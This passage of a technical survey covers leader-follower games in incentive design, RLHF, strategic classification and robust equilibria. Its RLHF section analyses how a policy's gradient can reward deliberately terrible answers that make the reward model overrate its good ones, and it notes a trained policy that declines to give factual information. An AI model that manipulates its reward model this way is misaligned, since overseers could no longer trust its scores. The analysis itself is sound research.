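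RE-HG also worked when some of its assumptions were wrong. Its return stayed between −128.4 and −129.5 when the true reward contained interactions that its features could not represent, and near −128 when followers stopped planning early. In a smaller four-zone building, and in a game where the leader pushes a moving object that the follower tries to hold still, RE-HG performed about as well as the oracle. All these followers are simulated, and most maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, as the method assumes.

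### Paying several followers

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) studies side payments without an entropy bonus. Each follower solves its own decision process, unaffected by the others, but the leader's reward depends on what they all do. If several policies are equally good for a follower, it chooses the one that is best for the leader. The leader optimises payments and policies together, under the value-function constraint described earlier, applied here to the followers' total reward.

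Even when followers act independently of each other, the leader's decisions about them depend on one another. In one example, the leader earns 5 if either of two followers changes its destination and 6 if both do. The first follower switches for a payment of 1 and the second for 2. Once the first has switched, paying the second 2 to switch as well would raise the leader's earnings by only 1.

| Payments | Leader's reward | After payments |
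|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to the first | 5 | 4 |
| 2 to the second | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 3 |

All four choices are stationary points, because a slightly different payment either costs more or loses a follower. Only the second row is optimal.

Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point. The proof relies on a PL condition with one constant for all policies. The two-junction follower violates this condition as stated, so the guarantee seems to need a further assumption, such as that the follower has some chance of starting in each state.

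In one experiment, two robots cross a six-by-six grid, and the leader pays them to end at goals they would not otherwise choose. The payments start at 2 each, and only the initial policies differ.

| Initial policies | Final payments | Leader's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' best responses | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Best for the leader | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to comply, one unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

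The run that started from the followers' actual behaviour earned almost nothing, because payments of 2 were too small to change what the robots did and the algorithm then lowered the payments. The successful run started from the behaviour the leader wanted and raised the payments until they supported it. A designer who can simulate the followers could try both starts and keep the better result.

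## Who leads and who follows when a language model is trained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers to a prompt. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train the policy to maximise its average score minus β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and penalising it helps keep the text fluent. In iterative RLHF, they collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and repeat.

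The policy and the reward model depend on each other, so either can lead. If the reward model leads, the policy's training run is the follower, and the designer chooses scores by anticipating the policy they will produce. If the policy leads, the reward model follows because it is trained on the policy's answers. As with spam filters and spammers, which description fits better depends on how fast each is updated. The policy leads if it changes slowly while engineers retrain the reward model almost to convergence, and the reward model leads if it stays fixed while the policy trains to convergence.

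### A closed-form response

When the reward model leads, the follower's best response has a formula. For any β above zero, the best policy is

π(answer) = π₀(answer) · e^(score/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the original model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax of the previous section, weighted by the original model's probabilities.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1. Before training, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning text 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2, respectively. If training uses these values as rewards, the trained policy gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time.

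Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, solves the formula for the score, giving β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of comparisons, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the extra term cancels. In the example, the probabilities of 23% and 77% recover the score difference of 1. Engineers can therefore drop the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Every policy that gives some probability to each of the original model's possible answers is the best response to some scores, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing scores.

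This removes the inner optimisation, but only under certain conditions. The formula describes the best of all possible probability distributions, and a network of limited size may not be able to represent it. If the comparisons come from the policy's own answers, the training data still change with the policy, and a program that treats each batch as fixed ignores this effect. When the policy leads, the formula does not help, because optimising the policy then requires the reward model's response.

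The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three equally large groups of people who rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, the best-fitting scores imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, although only a third do. With β = 1 and an original model that gives each answer equally often, a model trained with DPO would then give A 57% of the time. Leaving out a different pair would favour a different answer.

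### Choosing scores that differ from the user's values

Wang and colleagues point out that a leader can do better than announce honest scores. In the political example, the honest scores of 1 and 2 give the user an average value of 1.23. Announcing 0 and 3 instead raises the probability of the neutral answer to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

In the closed form, raising an answer's score changes the user's average value at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its value exceeds the average, divided by β. The leader therefore gains by exaggerating, raising the score of every answer that is better than average and lowering all the others, and it would do so forever without a limit. But the user's values come from a learned model, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the original one, so Wang and colleagues restrict scores to between 0 and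 B. They prove that the best scores are B for every answer whose value is above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it, and that the threshold equals the resulting average value. A program can find the threshold without a gradient, by sampling ten answers from the original model and repeatedly halving an interval. In practice they replace the sharp step with a smooth one, so that similar answers do not get very different scores.

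They tested this with two models of about eight billion parameters, using the scores to steer word choice without retraining. Shaped scores gave a higher average reward than unshaped ones in all six comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.32, although the reward model that measured this had also guided the answers. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers at least as good as the unshaped ones 67% of the time on average. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also reach it if a third of the comparisons were ties.

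### When the policy leads

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study the opposite order, in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. The policy's parameters are x and the reward model's are y. The policy is trained to maximise its average score minus the KL penalty, so f is the negative of this. The implicit gradient has the usual direct and response terms. The direct term is the ordinary policy gradient, which standard RLHF uses alone. The response term, which they call the parameter-steering gradient, measures how the policy's answers change the reward model and, through it, the policy's later scores.

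They rewrite the response term with the influence functions mentioned earlier. If an answer a with training loss ℓ(a) counts slightly more, the reward model's best parameters shift by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(a) per unit of extra weight. When the policy makes an answer more likely, that answer gets more weight in the reward model's training data. The full gradient is therefore an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward for each answer,

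r(a) − ḡᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(a),

where r(a) is the current score and ḡ is the gradient, with respect to y, of the policy's average score. The second term is the amount by which training on slightly more of this answer would change that average.

Without this term, training can lead to worthless answers. Suppose x is the length of an answer, and its true value is 4x − x², which is highest at x = 2 and zero at x = 4. The reward model gives the answer a score of xy, where y is the only number it can adjust, and there is no KL penalty. After training on answers of length x, the reward model sets y = 4 − x, which scores them correctly. If the policy's update treats y as fixed, the slope is 4 − x, so the answers get longer until they are worthless at x = 4. The response term is −x, because each extra unit of length lowers y by 1 and y is multiplied by x. Including it makes the slope 4 − 2x, so the policy stops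 at x = 2, where the answers are most valuable.

Gauthier and colleagues call the first outcome alignment collapse. They argue that the policy moves towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, and that by the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has moved on to another. They prove that standard training ends at a suboptimal point in one special case, where the reward model is linear and takes one gradient step per round. The proof does not show that the full gradient would do better in general.

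### Correction or manipulation?

The full gradient maximises the score that the policy earns after retraining, not the true value of its answers. It gave the right length above because the score and the true value were equal at every length. When they differ, the response term can encourage the policy to manipulate the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe the optimal policy as naturally self-correcting, but note that answers earn a bonus when they cause the reward model to overrate them.

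Suppose a policy can give good answers, worth 1, or terrible answers, worth −5. The reward model has one parameter, y, and scores good answers y and terrible answers −y. If every answer is good, training sets y = 1. If a share p of the answers is terrible, minimising the squared error gives y = 1 + 4p. The average score is then (1 − 2p)(1 + 4p), which is highest at p = 1/8.

| Share of terrible answers | Score of a good answer | Average score | Average true value |
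|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

At p = 0, the ordinary policy gradient is −2, which discourages terrible answers, but the response term adds +4, so the full gradient is +2 and encourages them. The policy gives some terrible answers because they make the reward model overrate the good ones.

Adding a constant to the reward model's formula removes this incentive. If training minimises the squared error and does not penalise the constant, the average score over the policy's answers equals the average rating, even when individual scores are wrong. Including the response term therefore serves the user if the reward model has such a constant, engineers retrain the model to convergence on the current policy's answers, and the ratings are accurate. Reward models trained on comparisons lack this guarantee, because comparisons determine only the differences between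 scores.

Inaccurate ratings change what the policy maximises. If raters in the length example overvalued long answers and rated them 6x − x², the policy would follow the full gradient to x = 3, where the rating is highest but the true value is 3 instead of 4. Ignoring the response term would still be worse, because the policy would continue to x = 6.

If the reward model can match the true values exactly, the gradient of its loss is zero for every answer. The response term is then also zero, apart from any effect of regularisation, and there is nothing to correct or manipulate.

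### A remedy that changes the gradient

As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds the response term to the policy's reward with a positive weight γ. This does not penalise steering itself. In its exact form, FPO would therefore reinforce the incentive to give terrible answers in the example above.

The version they use in experiments makes two simplifications. It replaces H with the identity matrix, as in the shortcut described earlier, and it replaces ḡ with the gradient of the answer's own score. For squared error, the added term becomes

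−γ(r(a) − U(a))‖∇r(a)‖²,

where U(a) is the answer's true value. This always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones. At p = 0 in the example, a terrible answer has a score of −1 and a true value of −5, so the correction with γ = 1 is −4, whereas the exact term is +4. The simplification reverses the sign and removes the incentive to manipulate. The practical remedy is thus safer here because it departs from the leader's gradient.

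However, this relaxed correction requires the true value, which engineers do not normally know. If γ‖∇r(a)‖² equals 1, adding the correction to the score gives U(a), so the policy maximises the true value. An experiment that compares relaxed FPO with standard RLHF therefore also compares training with access to the true value to training without it.

Gauthier and colleagues also propose a lookahead version that does not need this access. It uses the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated. For comparisons, this version uses the change in the score difference between two answers to estimate how overconfident the reward model is.

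### Toy experiments

In the first simulation, the policy chooses 50 numbers, of which only three affect the true value. A linear reward model starts with random weights on the other 47. Over 300 rounds of standard training, the policy increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers and the true value fell, while relaxed FPO ended close to the best choice. At that best choice, γ‖∇r‖² is 1.2 with the experiment's settings, which makes the corrected reward 1.2 times the true value minus 0.2 times the reward model's score. Access to the true value could therefore explain most of relaxed FPO's success.

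The second simulation has ten numbers, and its reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on only the 50 most recent outputs. After 4,000 rounds, standard training again ended far from the best choice, while relaxed FPO reached it. Results were similar across five random seeds. But widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse under standard training, and keeping all past data also brought standard training close to the best choice. These ordinary changes do not require the true values during the policy's updates, so engineers would do well to try them first.

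Gauthier and colleagues also checked their assumption that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. The assumption failed at all 81 points they examined, with curvature as low as −10.2 in some direction. At those points, the formula for the response term does not describe a best response. Cai, Zhao and colleagues note more generally in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) that leader-follower accounts of alignment assume a selected best response, which a neural reward model may not provide.

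Replacing H with the identity matrix changed the direction of the correction only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This check appears to test only that replacement, not the replacement of ḡ, which reversed the sign in the example.

### The language-model experiment

In the main test, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt, the program chose the answer with the highest score or corrected score, and the policy trained on it. The "true" preferences came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model rather than from people, and favoured whichever answer that copy assigned a higher probability per word fragment.

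Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO and standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO and standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO and lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

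The lookahead comparison is the fairer test, because neither method uses the true preferences to choose answers. The advantage it shows is small. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029 for a one-sided test, or 0.057 for a two-sided one. Each method was trained only once, so the test does not account for variation between training runs.

The lookahead estimate had the same sign as the reward model's actual error in 93% of cases, and the correction changed the chosen answer in 45% of rounds. Scores on general knowledge tests stayed about the same for all three policies.

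The relaxed version's lead may be due in part to the judge's instructions, which were to penalise confident false statements. In several published samples, the relaxed policy declines to give information, including on whether vaccines alter DNA. The comparisons also leave out the original model, so they do not show whether standard training made it worse. The results suggest that the correction can help, but they are weak evidence that a collapse occurred in the language model.

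### Borrowing only the order of play

Pásztor and colleagues, and Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a different kind of game. One policy answers a prompt, and a second policy, the follower, sees that answer before writing its own. The two policies have exactly opposite objectives, so the response term vanishes, as in other min-max problems without binding constraints. Ordinary gradients are then enough, as long as the follower stays close to its best response. Both papers use a higher learning rate for the follower to keep it close.

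| Method | Leader | Follower | How the leader accounts for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reward model | Policy | Closed form |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward provider | Language model | Closed form and a threshold |
| PARL | Reward model | Policy | Implicit gradient |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | Implicit gradient in the theory, simplified correction in the experiments |
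| Pásztor and colleagues | Answering policy | Improving policy | Min-max, so ordinary gradients |
| Formenti and colleagues | Answering policy | Challenging policy | Min-max, so ordinary gradients |

Wang and colleagues consider the second derivatives that PARL needs impractical for language models.

In Pásztor and colleagues' game, the leader tries to write an answer that is hard to improve on, and the follower tries to write one that people prefer to it. Because the follower sees the actual answer and not just the leader's probabilities, the leader gains nothing from randomising, unlike the leader in the security games described earlier.

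The follower is useful when preferences form a cycle. With the three equal groups above, a Nash equilibrium picks each answer a third of the time, so a user has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite within three attempts. If the follower instead keeps replacing each answer with the one that most people prefer to it, the user sees all three answers in three attempts.

In tests with a model of half a billion parameters, a preference model favoured the leader's answers over the original model's 73% of the time, about the same as for a Nash method. It favoured the follower's improved answers 80% of the time. The Nash method's model did no better when it tried to improve its own answers, so the extra attempt alone does not explain the follower's gain. With a model of eight billion parameters, the follower won 45% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, and the leader won 35%.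 But the follower did worse on a test of following precise instructions, with 62% accuracy compared with 72% for the leader and 67% for the original model.

Formenti and colleagues use the order of play to look for errors in preference models. They train five such models on separate data and measure how much their predictions disagree. The leader writes answers that keep disagreement low, while the follower writes an alternative answer that makes the models disagree as much as possible. People could then label the comparisons with the most disagreement. The models' average prediction was more often wrong when they disagreed more. It was right for 92% of the comparisons in the lowest tenth by disagreement and 59% in the highest tenth.

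After training, 9.6% of the pairs the two policies wrote were flagged for high disagreement and confirmed as errors by another language model, up from 4.4% before training. But the untrained policies produced more errors overall, 34.3% against 19.4%. Far fewer of their pairs were flagged, and roughly 44% of those were errors, compared with 30% after training. If labels are expensive and generating text is cheap, the untrained policies may find more errors for the same budget. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it is unknown which set of errors would improve the models more.

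## What happens when real agents do not respond as modelled?

If firm 1 in the duopoly commits to 6 and its rival always produces 4, firm 1 earns 12 instead of the predicted 18. It could have earned 16 by producing 4 itself. The error does not show up in the implicit gradient, which is calculated from the modelled rival's response and is exactly zero when firm 1 produces 6 and that rival produces 3.

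Observing the rival's actual output solves only part of the problem. Suppose firm 1 uses the observed output of 4 in its gradient but still assumes that the rival cuts output by half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds. The gradient is then 1.5q₁ − 8, so firm 1 stops at 5.33 and earns 14.2. The remaining error is in the slope of the rival's response, which firm 1 cannot estimate from a single observation.

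### How people read a scoring rule

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people on the survey site Prolific to advise a relative on a college application. Each participant divided ten hours between parts of the application, such as a résumé and a cover letter, which an AI system would score. A bar graph showed the true weight of each part. A part gained 5 points an hour for the first four hours, 2.5 for the next four and 1 after that. When the application had two parts with unequal weights, the best split was eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter.

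| Version | Best split | Everything on one part | Other splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were unequal, participants spent too little time on the most important part, falling short by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. In the last version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best choice was to spend none. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underestimate large weights and overestimate small ones, much as they do with probabilities. But the task also requires some arithmetic about diminishing returns, so misjudging the weights may not explain every error. The application was also hypothetical, and people might take more care with a real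 one.

Such mistakes can help or hurt the classifier's designer. In the earlier lender example, applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 0.5, and they can fake up to 0.2 points. The table shows the share of wrong decisions when applicants behave as modelled and when they do not.

| Threshold | As modelled | Nobody fakes | Everyone aims 0.05 too low | People can fake 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
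| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The threshold of 0.7 is perfect under the model, but it wrongly rejects a fifth of all applicants if nobody fakes. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this error over-defence. They call the opposite error under-defence, which occurs when people manipulate more than the designer expected. They explain both with prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overweight small probabilities. For example, someone who dreads the effort of faking may give up, while someone who overrates a slim chance may go further than a rational applicant would.

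If everyone aims too low, unqualified people fall short of a threshold of 0.5, but qualified people fall short of a threshold of 0.7. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove more generally that when people misjudge a classifier's weights, the firm can do better or worse than it would with rational people. It can do worse even if it knows about the bias and adjusts for it.

Secrecy makes such misjudgements more likely. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues define the price of opacity as the difference in error between a secret classifier and a public one. If applicants guess that a secret threshold of 0.7 is 0.65, the difference is 20 percentage points. People may also ask a language model for advice before they respond, as *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) points out, so biases measured in unaided people may not apply to them.

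### A field experiment with real payments

The best evidence that a designer can anticipate how real people will respond comes from a study in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that imitates the ones lenders there use to score borrowers by their phone use. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

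The experiment measured the follower's response instead of assuming it. In the first weeks the app only recorded normal behaviour. It then offered randomly chosen payments for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, which showed how far each behaviour moves when a rule rewards it. If w is the list of weights in a linear scoring rule, the model predicts that

behaviour = normal behaviour + Mw,

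where M is a matrix that the researchers estimated from these payments. M is the derivative of the best response, which earlier sections computed from the follower's objective. The designer then chooses w to minimise the squared prediction error on the shifted behaviour. Participants found it easier to change outgoing messages and calls than incoming ones, and those who called themselves tech-savvy found manipulation easier in general.

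In the final phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The adjusted rules were more accurate on average than rules from LASSO, the standard method that ignores manipulation. Telling participants the exact rule worsened the standard rules' performance by 23% and the adjusted rules' by 9.3%. Anticipating the response removed 59% of the performance loss from transparency, with a standard error of 18.7 points and a 95% interval from about 22% to 96%.

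The prediction task was hard even without manipulation. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in characteristics such as income and intelligence. The participants also competed for small weekly payments rather than loans. Still, the test involved people who had money at stake and could respond however they liked, whereas most studies of strategic classification simulate the responses.

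### Followers who make mistakes at random

A leader can also build mistakes into its model. Under quantal response, the follower chooses action j with probability

e^(uⱼ/β) / Σₖ e^(uₖ/β),

where uⱼ is the action's payoff to the follower. Better actions are more likely, but none is certain. This is the same softmax that an entropy bonus produced for reinforcement learners, except that β now measures how error-prone the follower is.

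Quantal response also smooths jumps. In the earlier two-by-two game, a perfect follower switches from right to left as p, the leader's probability of playing top, passes ½. The leader earns 1 + p from left and 2 more from right, so under quantal response its average payoff is

1 + p + 2/(1 + e^((2p − 1)/β)),

which has a slope everywhere. At p = ½ the slope is 1 − 1/β, or −9 for β = 0.1 and −99 for β = 0.01.

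| β | Best p | Leader's payoff at best p | Leader's payoff at p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 2.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 3.47 | 3.25 |
| 0 | Just below 0.5 | Almost 3.5 | 3.49 |

Playing top with probability 0.49 to avoid the tie is a poor choice against a follower with β = 0.1. The leader does better by making right clearly more attractive than left.

The leader has to estimate β from data. Researchers on security games have fitted quantal response and its extensions to the choices of people playing the attacker in experiments. Nguyen and co-authors fitted a related model, CAPTURE, to twelve years of rangers' records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers miss some of the poachers' snares, so the model estimates the chance of an attack separately from the chance that rangers detect it.

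### Guarding against near-optimal responses

A model of mistakes can itself be wrong. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, assume only that the follower picks some action whose payoff to the follower is less than δ below the best. The leader prepares for whichever of these actions is worst for the leader. This extends the pessimistic convention, which protects the leader against exact ties, to near-ties. The approach applies whether the follower misjudges its payoffs, misreads the leader's strategy or fails to work out the best reply.

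In the two-by-two game, the leader can rule out left only if the follower's payoff from right is at least δ higher. It therefore sets p = (1 − δ)/2 and gets a payoff of 3.5 − δ/2. With δ = 0.1, the leader plays top with probability 0.45 and its payoff falls by only 0.05.

In other games, the leader's loss from robustness depends on how strongly it can steer the follower. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap, Δ, as the largest margin by which the leader can make any given follower action better than all the others. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ. It can stay within this bound by playing its usual optimal strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and otherwise the strategy that makes the desired response most attractive. Once δ exceeds Δ, the loss can jump. In the two-by-two game, Δ is 1, and for any larger δ the leader can no longer rule out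 the follower playing left, so its guaranteed payoff drops from 3 to 2.

Robust strategies are harder to compute. The leader can normally solve one linear program per follower action, but Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the robust solution to within 1/(2n) is NP-hard, where n is the number of follower actions. Their exact method takes time that grows like 2ⁿ, so it is practical only when the follower has few actions. Using the usual optimal strategy instead can lower the leader's guaranteed payoff, by at least ¼ in one game they construct.

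The bound of δ/Δ applies to followers with a finite list of actions. When choices are continuous, a follower can change its behaviour a lot and lose little. In the duopoly, a rival that answers 6 with 4 earns 8 instead of 9, a loss of only 1. In general, a rival willing to lose δ can produce √δ more than its best response. Firm 1's robust output is then 6 − √δ, which is 5 for δ = 1.

| Firm 1's output | Profit if rival responds optimally | Profit if rival always produces 4 | Worst profit for δ = 1 |
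|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

Producing 5 instead of 6 lowers firm 1's profit by 0.5 if its model is right and raises it by 3 if the rival is stubborn. Even δ = 0.01 lowers the profit that firm 1 can guarantee by 0.6, because the rival's profit is nearly flat around its peak.

The problem is worse with several followers. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) notes that the set of equilibria among them can be very sensitive to the leader's choice. A computer usually finds only an approximately optimal choice, and the followers may respond to it quite differently than to the exact optimum. The paper also questions the optimistic convention that followers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the leader. That equilibrium may be worse for some followers than another outcome and better for none, so they have little reason to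 settle on it.

### Followers who mislead a learning leader

A rival that always produces the same amount may be doing so to influence what firm 1 learns. Suppose firm 1 does not know its rival's costs and learns by trying different outputs. If the rival always gives its best response, firm 1 eventually settles on 6 and the rival earns 9 a round. If the rival instead always produces 6, firm 1 learns that its own best output is 3, and the rival earns 18. Compared with best responding, the rival earns 9 less in each round that both firms produce 6, because the price is then zero, and 9 more in each round after firm 1 switches to 3. In a long game, the rival therefore gains by acting as the leader, even though it was modelled as the follower.

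*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies when knowing the game gives a player this kind of advantage. Two players repeatedly play one game, drawn at random from a known distribution. Each receives a signal about which game it is and chooses a learning algorithm for the whole interaction. The paper looks for equilibria, which are pairs of algorithms where neither player would gain by switching to another. It compares each player's long-run payoff with its Stackelberg value, which is what the player would earn by committing first with full knowledge of the game.

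If one player knows the game exactly, there is always an equilibrium in which that player earns its Stackelberg value. The less informed player has no such guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a distribution of games for which no equilibrium gives this player its Stackelberg value on average. Either the player never learns enough about the game, or it learns enough but cannot use the knowledge, because if it did, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that hid that information.

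The result changes if neither player knows the game exactly. In some cases only the player with the worse signal earns its Stackelberg value, because it can identify the game faster during play.

Many earlier papers showed that an uninformed leader can always learn to earn its Stackelberg value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain that those results assume that at least one player does not plan ahead, typically a follower who responds only to the current round. That assumption seems reasonable for a loan applicant, who would gain nothing by spoiling an application to mislead the lender's next model. It is riskier for a large supplier, or for a group such as the ride-hailing drivers who logged off together. A leader faces the same risk when it infers a follower's rewards from the follower's behaviour.

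### Leaders that use no follower model

Any leader can do what the slowly updating classifier designer did earlier, and compare the results of nearby choices instead of modelling the follower. Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, analyse a method of this kind. In each round the leader picks a random direction v of length 1, announces both x and x + τv, and gives the followers time to adapt to each. If the leader has d variables, its gradient estimate is

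(d/τ) · [cost at x + τv − cost at x] · v.

The costs already include the followers' reactions, so the estimate covers both the direct term and the response term. In the duopoly, suppose firm 1 raises its output from 6 to 6.1 while its rival always produces 4. Firm 1's profit falls from 12 to 11.59, so the estimated slope of its cost is 4.1, close to the true value of 4. Firm 1 therefore cuts its output and ends near 4. Against a rival that responds optimally, the same procedure leads firm 1 to about 6. However, the procedure does not protect against deception, and a rival that always produces 6 would still drive firm 1 down to 3.

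Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared length of the gradient over T rounds is at most proportional to d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the followers have a single equilibrium for every x, that F is smooth and that the followers' adaptation converges. The guarantee therefore does not cover a follower that switches abruptly between alternatives.

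Reaching a gradient of length ε takes about d²/ε⁴ rounds, compared with 1/ε² for a leader with exact gradients. For d = 10 variables and ε = 0.1, that is a million rounds instead of 100, ignoring constants. Each round must also be long enough for the followers to settle, because the error from unsettled followers grows like d³. If each adaptation step halves their distance from equilibrium, about 17 steps per round are enough in this example. If the squared distance is only inversely proportional to the number of steps, the bound gives 100,000 steps per round.

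Few leaders could run so many trials on real people. Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on simulated tolls for the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The leader observed congestion but did not know how many people wanted to travel between any two places.

A rough model of the follower can shorten the search for a good rule. Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a simulation in which people manipulate three behaviours to raise their score. The designer sets a rule, observes how people respond and retrains on all the data so far. The simulation compares a starting rule that doesn't account for manipulation with one that does, but uses manipulation costs that are twice their true values and omit all interactions between behaviours.

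| Squared error after people respond | Starting rule ignores manipulation | Starting rule uses the wrong costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 3,961 | 10.8 |
| After one retraining | 626 | 4.4 |
| After two retrainings | 8.4 | 2.5 |

A rule with the correct costs has an error of 1.9. So the inaccurate model avoids almost all the damage of the first two rounds, and the data then correct most of its errors. But if nobody manipulated, the rule with the correct costs would have an error of 9.2, compared with only 0.3 for the rule that ignores manipulation.
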